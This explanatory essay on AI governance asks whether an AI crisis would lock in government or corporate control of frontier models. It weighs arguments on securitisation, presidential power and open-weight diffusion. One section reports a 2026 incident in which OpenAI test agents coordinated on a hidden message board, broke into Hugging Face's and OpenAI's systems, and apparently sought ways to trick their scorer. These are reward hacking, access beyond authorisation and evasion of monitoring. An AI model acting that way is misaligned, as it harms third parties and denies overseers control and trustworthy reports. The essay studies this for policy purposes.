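# Whether an AI crisis would lock in concentrated control over AI

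## What an AI crisis is and what it would mean for control to be locked in

After a serious accident or attack involving artificial intelligence (AI), a government, a military or intelligence agency, or a single company might take emergency control of the most capable AI models and the computers that run them. Some writers on AI policy expect such control to tighten and last. Others expect control to remain scattered or to be given back. A third group would like a single public authority over AI and worries more about the lack of one. These writers often use the same words for different things.

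### Frontier AI and what it takes to run it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the boundary moves as models improve, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do rather than by a fixed threshold for their size or the computing power used to train them.

Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, even if they had no part in making it. RAND, an American research institute, calls the weights an AI company's crown jewels and warns that anyone who stole them could abuse the model almost without restraint.

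Businesses currently own most of the compute and the weights. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that private corporations, rather than states, increasingly control the best models and the computing power behind them. A government that wanted emergency control would therefore have to get it from a handful of companies.

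### Three kinds of crisis

An AI crisis is an event that officials blame on AI and consider serious enough to justify measures outside normal procedure. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include any threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier system. The narrower definition suits the question of control better because it includes officials' reactions. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of worse to come. It becomes a crisis only if officials start turning to measures outside normal procedure.

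There is no agreement on how bad an AI event must be to warrant an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an AI system's escape from human oversight should trigger one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. California's frontier AI law sets a far lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and according to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model can qualify.

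The kind of event matters as much as its size, because it suggests who should take charge:

- A system acts beyond its authorisation. No hostile person stands behind it, and the developer holds the logs, the weights and the staff needed to stop it. The developer is the natural first responder, with a regulator or safety institute looking over its shoulder.
- People attack with AI, for instance by using a model to help make a biological weapon or to break into a power grid. This is work for police, intelligence services and perhaps the armed forces, and their measures would probably restrict who can reach the models.
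- A rival state takes a sudden lead. Nothing has broken and there is no culprit to arrest. The matter goes to heads of government and defence ministries, whose obvious remedy is to pool their own country's compute and researchers in order to catch up.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical scenario in which an American company automates AI research in 2029 with Chinese competitors close behind. The US government, afraid of being overtaken, merges all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives.

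Even when an AI system has acted on its own, who takes charge can depend on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents, such as many automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that companies and regulators install beforehand. For adversarial systems, he recommends a deliberate series of escalating measures, which need authorisation at the national-security level. Whoever judges that a system was adversarial therefore also helps decide who will be in command.

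The nearest real example of a system acting beyond its authorisation is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The test used agents, which are running copies of a model that pursue a task with software tools, and OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task set up a message board inside a shared store of software packages, and other agents found it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, counts about 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the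 agents' runs ended on the 12th. They seem mainly to have been seeking information that would help them trick the test's automated scorer. These figures are estimates, because METR's investigators left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 13 to 19 July, agents also worked their way into OpenAI's internal networks. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. It quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack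 surprised me*. Cotra judged it far more severe than any earlier misalignment incident on public record and doubted that there would be another warning in time.

It was not a loss of control in the strict sense, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI could still stop the runs once it noticed them, but it did not notice them until 19 July. In the meantime, outsiders could not tell what kind of event it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent was responsible, without knowing which model powered it. Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That was reasonable if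 a criminal or a foreign service was behind the agent, and for five days the public facts fitted that explanation as well as the true one.

A mistake like this could matter a lot in a larger emergency. The Strategist points out that Australia would probably handle an AI incident under its arrangements for cyberattacks, which put the cybersecurity minister in charge, although some incidents, such as a model coaching someone through making a biological weapon, would involve no breach of a computer system. Powers assigned in the first days on the basis of a wrong description of the event may be awkward to reassign after the description is corrected.

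### Control, and when it becomes permanent

Owning a model is different from controlling it. A developer that publishes its model's weights may keep its legal rights in the model, but it can no longer decide who runs it or for what purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the risks then spread irreversibly across borders, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. A government can also gain control without buying shares in the developer. Gradual growth in state control over AI companies that leaves their ownership unchanged is usually called soft nationalisation.

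Control over AI covers two powers. The power to stop is the ability to prevent others from training, releasing or running a model. The power to use is the ability to run a frontier model for one's own ends, which takes weights, compute and usually skilled staff. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would make developers build in a way for the government to shut down their models, according to a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint. That switch alone would not let the government use a model for surveillance or weapons design. A spy who copied the weights to a foreign data centre could run the model but could not stop anyone else from running it. Consolidation is the movement of either power from several bodies to one, and it is most worrying when a single body ends up with both.

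Emergency control can persist for years without being locked in. Suppose that after an attack, a president puts every large data centre under one agency's orders for ninety days, and the legislature renews the order each year for a decade. The control has persisted beyond the emergency, but a new majority could repeal the order or a court could strike it down, and the agency's staff would carry out the ruling. Control is locked in when nobody except its holder can any longer undo it in practice. In this example, that would happen if the agency's own AI systems ran the data centres and guarded the doors, so that a vote for repeal would have no effect. Gruetzemacher draws a similar line for runaway machines, between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Persistent control can also be extremely costly to end, but it isn't locked in while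 someone other than its holder can still end it.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that an AI crisis would lock in concentrated control is really four claims in a row:

1. The crisis leads to exceptional measures.
2. The measures put control in one body.
3. The measures last until machines can do the enforcing that people do now.
4. After that, nobody outside the controlling body can undo its control.

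Any of these claims can fail. Officials may treat the event as an ordinary security breach, or decide that they cannot slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal model of why they might not slow down. In its race between AI developers, a disaster reduces the payoffs of leader and follower equally, so the risk of one leaves the pressure to race about the same. If officials do adopt exceptional measures, these may spread power among several agencies, courts and outside auditors. The third claim depends on whether the measure lasts until machines can replace soldiers, police, officials and technicians. A six-year measure would still be in force if such machines arrived in five years, but would have ended long before if they took twenty. Even a ruler with automated enforcers may face other states, or domestic rivals with their own models.

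The probability of lock-in by this route, given that a crisis has happened, is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(lock-in by this route | crisis) = P(measures | crisis) × P(one body | measures) × P(lasting | one body) × P(irreversible | lasting)

Each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened, so the last one, for instance, is the chance of irreversibility given that one body has already held control until the machines arrived. The four events don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, but each estimate must be made under these assumptions and may differ a good deal from an estimate made without them.

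The numbers below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Link | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis leads to exceptional measures | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Measures put control in one body | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Control lasts until machines can enforce it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Nobody outside can then undo it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.144, about 14% | 0.0036, about 0.4% |

The two results differ by a factor of forty, although the estimates for any single link differ by at most a factor of three. Someone who holds the higher view throughout, but comes to think that measures would seldom put control in one body, drops from about 14% to about 5%. Asking whether a person believes in lock-in is therefore not much use, since two people may agree that a crisis would bring emergency powers but disagree about whether the powers would last. The disagreement is about particular links,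 and evidence on one may have no bearing on the next. These results assume that a crisis happens, so they must be multiplied by the chance of a crisis over some period to get the chance of lock-in by this route.

### The comparison with a world without a crisis

Hadshar describes several ways control over AI could also become concentrated without an emergency. Automation could shift income from workers to the owners of capital and let small groups do what now takes a large workforce. The first company to automate AI research might get so far ahead that nobody catches up. A firm that supplied most of a government's revenue would have little need for emergency powers to get what it wanted, and people who learned about the world through that firm's AI systems might not notice what was happening. She also lists forces that work against concentration, such as strong competition that gives many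 groups equally good models.

What a crisis contributes, then, is a difference:

P(lock-in | crisis) − P(lock-in | no crisis)

The difference can be negative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lock-in has a 10% chance without a crisis, and that a crisis would frighten legislatures into oversight strict enough to cut the chance of lock-in by the ordinary economic and political routes to 5%. Adding the emergency route at the lower estimate of 0.4% gives a total of 5.4%, so the crisis makes lock-in less likely. At the higher estimate of 14.4%, the total is 19.4%, so the crisis nearly doubles the chance of lock-in.

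History gives some support to the hopeful case. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and tighter rules for banks. They claim only that crises often produce some kind of governance, not that they reliably produce good governance. Their explanation is that a crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes, but weaker vetoes would help an official who wants sole control of the data centres as much as one who wants an inspectorate. Reactors and banks also did not threaten to replace the people who enforced the rules on them, so these cases are relevant to the first two links of the chain but provide little evidence about the last.

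Much may depend on which laws and institutions are already in place when the crisis comes. Chatham House finds that emergencies speed up the use of existing legal mandates, forums and procedures but rarely create them from scratch. This suggests that a country that already had working inspectors and only narrow emergency powers would have a fair chance of emerging with stronger checks, while one with broad emergency powers and no inspectors would be more likely to end up with a single agency in charge.

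## The case that emergency control would tighten and stay

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes on AI policy, gives the fullest statement of this view in his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*. He begins with how early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who kept private armies. States have since kept their monopoly on violence by bringing each new instrument of force under their control, from tanks to surveillance. He thinks frontier AI now threatens that monopoly. The best closed models can already do serious damage to computer systems, and he expects equally dangerous models to run on consumer hardware eventually unless someone intervenes. He doubts that any government would tolerate that.

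He calls the likely response securitisation, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat that justifies breaking normal rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, adds that fewer people then make the decisions, with less debate, disclosure and oversight. Leicht expects this in the United States and divides it into an early, middle and late game.

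### From requests to commands

In the early game, the government has no law to enforce. Officials tell developers they would like a say in decisions that affect security, and the developers go along, partly because they fear the consequences of refusing and partly because their own products alarm them. As a result, nobody finds out whether the government could have forced them. Leicht places August 2026 in this stage. By then the administration had delayed plans at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and its export controls had taken one Anthropic model off the market. He concludes that no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first.

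RUSI explains why asking is the sensible choice for a company. Without a shared standard, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and one that officials have just labelled a supply-chain risk has little leverage. A firm in good standing can win lucrative business from security agencies.

A more recent request reportedly went beyond release dates to research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The report rests on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed or denied it. According to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen,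 2026), OpenAI had reportedly isolated this research within the company even earlier. If the reports are right, the government has used an informal request to influence what laboratories study, well before there is anything to release.

Leicht thinks the middle game began with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and officials help to select those partners. Leicht expects this early access to become a veto in practice. A release could slip without anyone forbidding it, for example because someone mentions a worrying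 capability in a briefing, the tests take longer than planned, and a phone call waits until after the weekend.

The order's text counts against him on one point. Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Formally, then, a company can refuse. But section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already hold by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic. RUSI remarks that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. A slow review works as a veto because developers know the government might use its powers against them if they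 stopped waiting.

Leicht expects officials to treat openly published models differently in the middle game, since there is no company to keep waiting. They can tighten procurement rules, pressure the cloud firms that host the models, and keep talking about the danger. The leading open models are Chinese, so officials can easily present them as stolen as well as dangerous. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has since warned that open models can serve "nefarious" purposes, though this warning falls well short of a restriction.

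Leicht deliberately leaves the later stages vague. He invites readers to spend an afternoon reading the two main sets of American export rules and the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry, and work out how fast a president could turn an AI company into a "locked-down quasi-governmental body". Such a company might keep its name and shareholders while officials decided whom it could employ, whom it could serve and which orders it had to fill first. Leicht only suggests this possibility, and doesn't show that the laws give a president this much power or that a court would allow its use.

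### Overreach, retreat and what stays

Leicht sees the same pattern at each stage. The government overreaches, critics force it to back down partway, and a milder version of the measure stays in effect.

Leicht's best example is the June order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, recounts that Trump was about to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. Trump signed the scaled-back version twelve days later. Leicht thinks Sacks won the public argument but gained only a short delay and a shorter review period. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the signed order as voluntary in form but significant as institution-building, with classified benchmarks at the NSA and a government-run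 review before release.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had met their August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by then a coalition of left and right was asking for publication, and that most developers of open models had been left out of the preview.

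Leicht thinks secrecy reinforces itself. Once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge and clearances for the next task, and nobody outside can check the claim. Timing also hurts the critics, because events move too fast for them during a shock and they relax between shocks, when everything looks normal.

A little arithmetic shows how much this pattern depends on the quiet periods. Let C be the amount of control after an incident, on some invented scale. Each new incident adds an amount a, the retreat takes back a share r of it, and between incidents ordinary politics wears away a share d of all the control built up so far:

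C(next) = (1 − d) × C + a × (1 − r)

Suppose a is 10 and r is 0.6, so each incident adds 10 points of control and critics win back 6 of them, leaving 4. If d is zero, nothing wears away between incidents, and ten incidents leave 40 points of control. If a fifth wears away each time, control never rises above 20 points, because at that level the loss between incidents is also 4 points. Leicht's forecast of steady tightening therefore holds only if d is close to zero or incidents keep getting larger or more frequent.

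American executive orders on AI provide mixed evidence on whether government controls last. President Biden signed a broad order in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so a new president can quickly undo a predecessor's measures. Yet the Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the rescinded one. Parts of the old policy returned within seventeen months, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, even though Trump had campaigned for none of Biden's agenda.

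### Why a lockdown could be stable

States have often failed to keep a technology to themselves. Printing spread through the Holy Roman Empire because no authority was strong enough to stop it. In the Crypto Wars of the 1990s, the US government tried and failed to restrict strong encryption. Leicht attributes that defeat to the technology itself, which every attempt failed to contain. Encryption is mathematics written as software, and anyone with a copy can make another.

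AI is easier for a government to control. Frontier models need advanced chips and large data centres, and the companies that own these depend on volatile investment and the government's goodwill. The government also needs the companies, for its strategic lead and for the stock market, and Leicht expects the companies to accept a good deal of control so that they can keep competing.

His other reason applies only to AI. Capabilities normally spread as later developers learn to reproduce them more cheaply, so exclusive control of today's best model is worth less every month. A government that controlled the best models could slow this spread by using them to detect anyone who was catching up and to track who makes and uses advanced chips. It could also use them to speed up its own research and widen its lead. Using the best models could therefore help the government keep its power to stop everyone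 else's, whereas the owner of a printing press could not stop other people's pamphlets by printing more of his own.

Leicht limits this argument to people who believe in truly powerful AI. A modest lead in a modestly useful technology would not let anyone police the world's chips. Openly published models are a harder problem for his argument. As Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw them, so they are much more like encryption than a data centre. A lockdown could hold despite such models only if they fell too far behind the frontier to matter. In June 2026 RUSI judged that the gap had narrowed sharply, with some open releases closing in on frontier systems in cyber tests. Orders from Washington also do not bind Chinese developers.

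### What a president could do with the machines

Leicht focuses mostly on how the executive would get control of the models and says less about what it would do with them. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, addresses that second question in a lecture from October 2025, which the Institute for Law and AI republished. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five mechanisms by which AI would concentrate power in the presidency. He thinks today's technology, or that of the next few years, is enough for all five. The first four expand what a president can do.

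He begins with emergency powers. Presidents claim some under the Constitution and get others from Congress, and courts usually defer to them. In his view, these powers have stayed within bounds because emergencies were rare and came to an end. AI favours attackers over defenders, so the sense of threat might never go away. He imagines a foreign power using AI against the electricity grid, the banks and the water supply. Within hours the president orders AI surveillance of all network traffic and automatic screening of financial transactions. The attack may be over in 48 hours, but the surveillance stays on in case there is another.

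The second mechanism is perfect enforcement. Congress has written harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would have time only for serious cases. An AI system that found every visa overstay and produced an enforcement action for each would make that assumption false. A president could answer critics by citing his constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and might even claim that it left him no choice.

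Control over AI could also give a government information dominance. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so the law does not limit how much the government can say. Until now the limits were practical, because messages took people and money to produce. With AI, a president under investigation could send every citizen a different defence, tailored to that person's worries, and citizens could stop agreeing on what the scandal was about.

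The fourth mechanism concerns national security, where secrecy already hides operations from Congress and the courts. AI adds a second layer of opacity, since even the officials in charge may be unable to explain why a system acted as it did. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this the "double black box". The speed of AI makes oversight harder still. In Rozenshtein's scenario, an American system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disrupts the foreign military's networks within three minutes. A duty officer and then the president learn about it afterwards.

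The fifth mechanism is tighter presidential control over officials. According to the theory of the unitary executive, all executive power belongs to the president personally, but nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, who can stall, misread an instruction or not know what the president wants. An AI system trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against them. It could also generate a presidential opinion on matters the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. As a precursor, Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency's use of a Meta model in early 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

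He thinks this last mechanism strengthens the other four, because an emergency order would reach every agency at once with nobody in between to slow it down. It could also keep an emergency measure in place after a court strikes it down, because somebody has to switch the system off, and officials whose every message passes through a loyalty check may hesitate to do it.

However, the fourth mechanism could expand the powers of the presidency while weakening the control that the fifth is supposed to give the president. A president who learns only afterwards of a counterattack that nobody can explain is hardly in command of it. Rozenshtein concedes that courts have sometimes stopped presidents, as when the Supreme Court returned the steel mills that Truman had seized and when it ruled on detention after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He regards the outcome as a choice that Americans are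 making gradually and could still refuse.

### Why the view needs no villain

Leicht calls the moves so far "neither Machiavellian nor malicious". In his account, a conscientious security official would want to know whether someone could strip the safeguards from a published model, whether a paying customer could find a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards), and whether thieves could get the weights out of a data centre. An honest company can reply only that these things are unlikely or would take some time. Officials who will have to answer for an attack want more assurance than that, and they have a duty to ask for it. So they add a restriction, and then add another when the next question comes up.

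The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research is an example of this. Some weeks later, in early December, the agency issued a public warning after AI companies privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The companies acted responsibly in telling the government. The agency, which protects military secrets and collects those of other countries, had good reason to want the work confined to a few people. If the agency did make the request, a field of research moved towards an intelligence agency's supervision even though no one had behaved badly.

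Clayton talks like an official of this kind. He said in an interview, covered in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that he didn't want to hold developers back. Leicht suspects that some developers would even be relieved to hand over part of the responsibility as their systems grow more frightening. He expects many outsiders to applaud too, because each step deals with a risk that everyone can see. So evidence that any side means well doesn't count against the view that emergency control would tighten and stay.

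### What would count against it

Leicht used to take the other side. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), he argued that a security takeover was not inevitable, because private money was funding progress, competition kept the American laboratories ahead, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the government to keep out. He allowed that an outside shock could override these factors, and he already thought securitisation would be irreversible once it had happened. He also warned that people who predict securitisation help to bring it about, a warning that applies to his own later prediction in *Locked Down*. His change of mind depends on the shocks continuing. A year or two without them, in which commercial interests regularly prevailed over security objections, would suggest that his earlier view was right.

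The view also depends on companies not resisting. If one developer released a model despite an official objection and then won in court or suffered no consequences, the others would learn that they could also refuse to comply.

Some of what remains would also have to survive ordinary politics. Congress could write a civilian agency's role into law or force publication of the secret framework. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the companies' dealings under Trump. Leicht would welcome a law soon but fears a late one, because Congress has often given the executive more power when legislating in a panic. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

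There is more new evidence on whether control is gathering in one place than on the argument's other premises, but it is mixed. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October Trump put Clayton, the head of the intelligence community, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment is a clear example of what Leicht describes. But the force's job is to coordinate and to send the president recommendations within 120 days. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and a Pentagon under secretary among its vice chairs. It also quotes a Democratic objection that the force has no durable backing from Congress.

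Civilian bodies also still have a role. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the standards institute NIST, part of the Commerce Department, developed voluntary guidance on AI incidents with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency. Under the voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September, the companies' own teams, outside auditors and board committees are responsible for monitoring. The deadlines are in December 2026 and January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Security officials have clearly taken a leading role in American AI policy since August, but their formal powers have grown much less than their prominence. Leicht's case for the near future rests on his claim that informal power is enough.

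## The case that control would stay dispersed or be given back

Different writers make different parts of the sceptical case, and they disagree about much else. The most detailed part is by a former technical employee of a frontier AI laboratory who writes as jhallard.

### What a government would get from a seized laboratory

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), assumes that a determined government can change any law that stands in its way, and asks what it would have after it won. A steel mill follows a known recipe, so a government that takes one over can go on making steel. A frontier laboratory has no such recipe. Much of what keeps it ahead is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which training settings are worth a bet or why a promising run went wrong. An official can order the company to hand over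 its chips, code and data, but not what its researchers know how to do.

Researchers can also leave. California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them change employers at will, and many of the most important researchers are already rich.

jhallard imagines the Department of War forcing Anthropic to retrain its Claude model so that it no longer refuses certain military and surveillance requests. Anthropic loses the legal fight and complies, but the job takes twice as long as usual, because staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Investors begin to worry about a seizure, and the company struggles to raise money for computing contracts worth up to tens of billions of dollars. The government guarantees the contracts and asks for board seats and security clearances in return, which slow the work further.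 It ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The government could avoid all this by taking a finished model and leaving the company alone. But jhallard expects such a model to drop out of the best closed models within three months, and within a year it might be worse than models a capable hobbyist can run at home.

One of jhallard's examples is now much weaker. Meta had hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each but, when jhallard wrote, had still not rejoined the leading laboratories. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored within three points of the best earlier OpenAI model on the Capabilities Index, a measure that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests. A company with enough money can apparently rebuild a frontier team fairly fast. But Meta's recruits came willingly, and researchers might be less willing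 to work for a government that had just seized their employer.

The argument also covers only a government's power to use AI. A government can still stop a laboratory by ruining it, and jhallard agrees that coercion is good at slowing companies down. jhallard also grants that some military uses don't need the best model. This may be even more true of domestic control, since a government that wanted to watch its citizens would only need to be better equipped than they were.

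### Whether automation removes the need for the staff

The best reply to jhallard comes from the same essay. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under government pressure, but one run by 15 executives with automated research beneath them is much more like a defence contractor, which governments know how to manage. On this view, a government could wait until the company no longer needed the researchers who might quit.

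Anthropic's own figures suggest that this is under way. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has also studied Anthropic's progress using non-public data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

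Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, warns against reading too much into Anthropic's chart. He notes that its top level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, is still at zero. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks.

He and his colleagues tested part of this in a study described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 post in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor. They gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original researchers rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the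 researchers knew they were judging a machine's work. Still, the agents were weakest in judgement, which is close to what jhallard means by tacit knowledge.

Even extensive automation might not remove the staff's leverage. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how the slow parts of a job limit its overall speed. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster than people did, then:

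speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 90% of the work (p = 0.9) and does it 100 times faster (s = 100), the laboratory works about nine times faster. The people doing the remaining tenth then account for about 92% of the time a project takes, so almost everything would stop if they left. Automation would leave fewer people able to halt the work, but each of them would be harder to do without. A government would probably find it easier to win over fifteen people than two hundred, so the drop in numbers probably matters more. With 26% of the work automated, most of it still needs a large staff, so jhallard's argument is strong for an emergency in the next year or so and gets weaker after that.

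### How far a short lead limits a monopoly

A government that locked down every American laboratory would still face models that anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Scores for single models are rough. The best estimate for Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open model, is 151.6, but its range of 148 to 159 overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5.

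If the lockdown began in January, by May people around the world could download models about as good as those the government had locked away. The government would keep sole use of the very best models, but it would never hold a monopoly on any capability for long. If the seizure also slowed the laboratories, as jhallard predicts, their lead over open developers would shrink. A laboratory working at half its former pace would lose half a month of its lead every month, so a four-month lead would disappear in eight months if open developers kept their pace.

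Running a downloaded model takes chips, and training a better one takes far more. Controlling chips is therefore the obvious way for a government to make a short lead last, though chip controls have their own difficulties. Without them, a lockdown covers only the companies the government can reach.

However, open models seem to lag further behind on the capabilities most likely to cause a crisis. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the cyber gap at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap, which it finds to be almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. If the same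 were true of Epoch's index, the gap there would be nearly eight months instead of four. The same analysis warns that private tests can also overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests sometimes run them badly.

All of these figures compare released models. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. A government with access inside a laboratory would have those unreleased models too, so its lead would be longer than the published lag.

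The spread of capability also depends on whether a few companies keep publishing their models. The strongest open models in Epoch's table are Chinese, but the table also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work, or Beijing told them to stop, the lag would grow even if Washington did nothing. The models already published would stay in circulation but fall further behind every month.

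A lead of several months may be enough for a single operation against a power grid or a bank, but it would bring lasting control only if the holder used those months to stop others from catching up. Leicht expects the holder to do so, so he and the sceptics disagree mainly about whether a government could gain control of chips in time.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on the spread of AI capability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a technology that will change society gradually, as electricity did, and remain under human control. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able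 to absorb harm from any source.

In their view, restriction concentrates power by design. It leaves fewer companies in the market, shifts decisions from users to developers and governments, and gives only researchers inside a few companies the deep access that safety research needs. It also creates single points of failure. When most computers ran Windows in the 2000s, one worm could infect a large share of them, and a flaw in a model everyone relied on would likewise expose everyone. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep the restriction working.

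They concede that if AI turned out to be an uncontrollable superintelligence, having only a few closely watched developers might be safer, and open models could make matters worse. They therefore recommend most resilience measures without reservation, but openness and competition only with caution and a readiness to change course.

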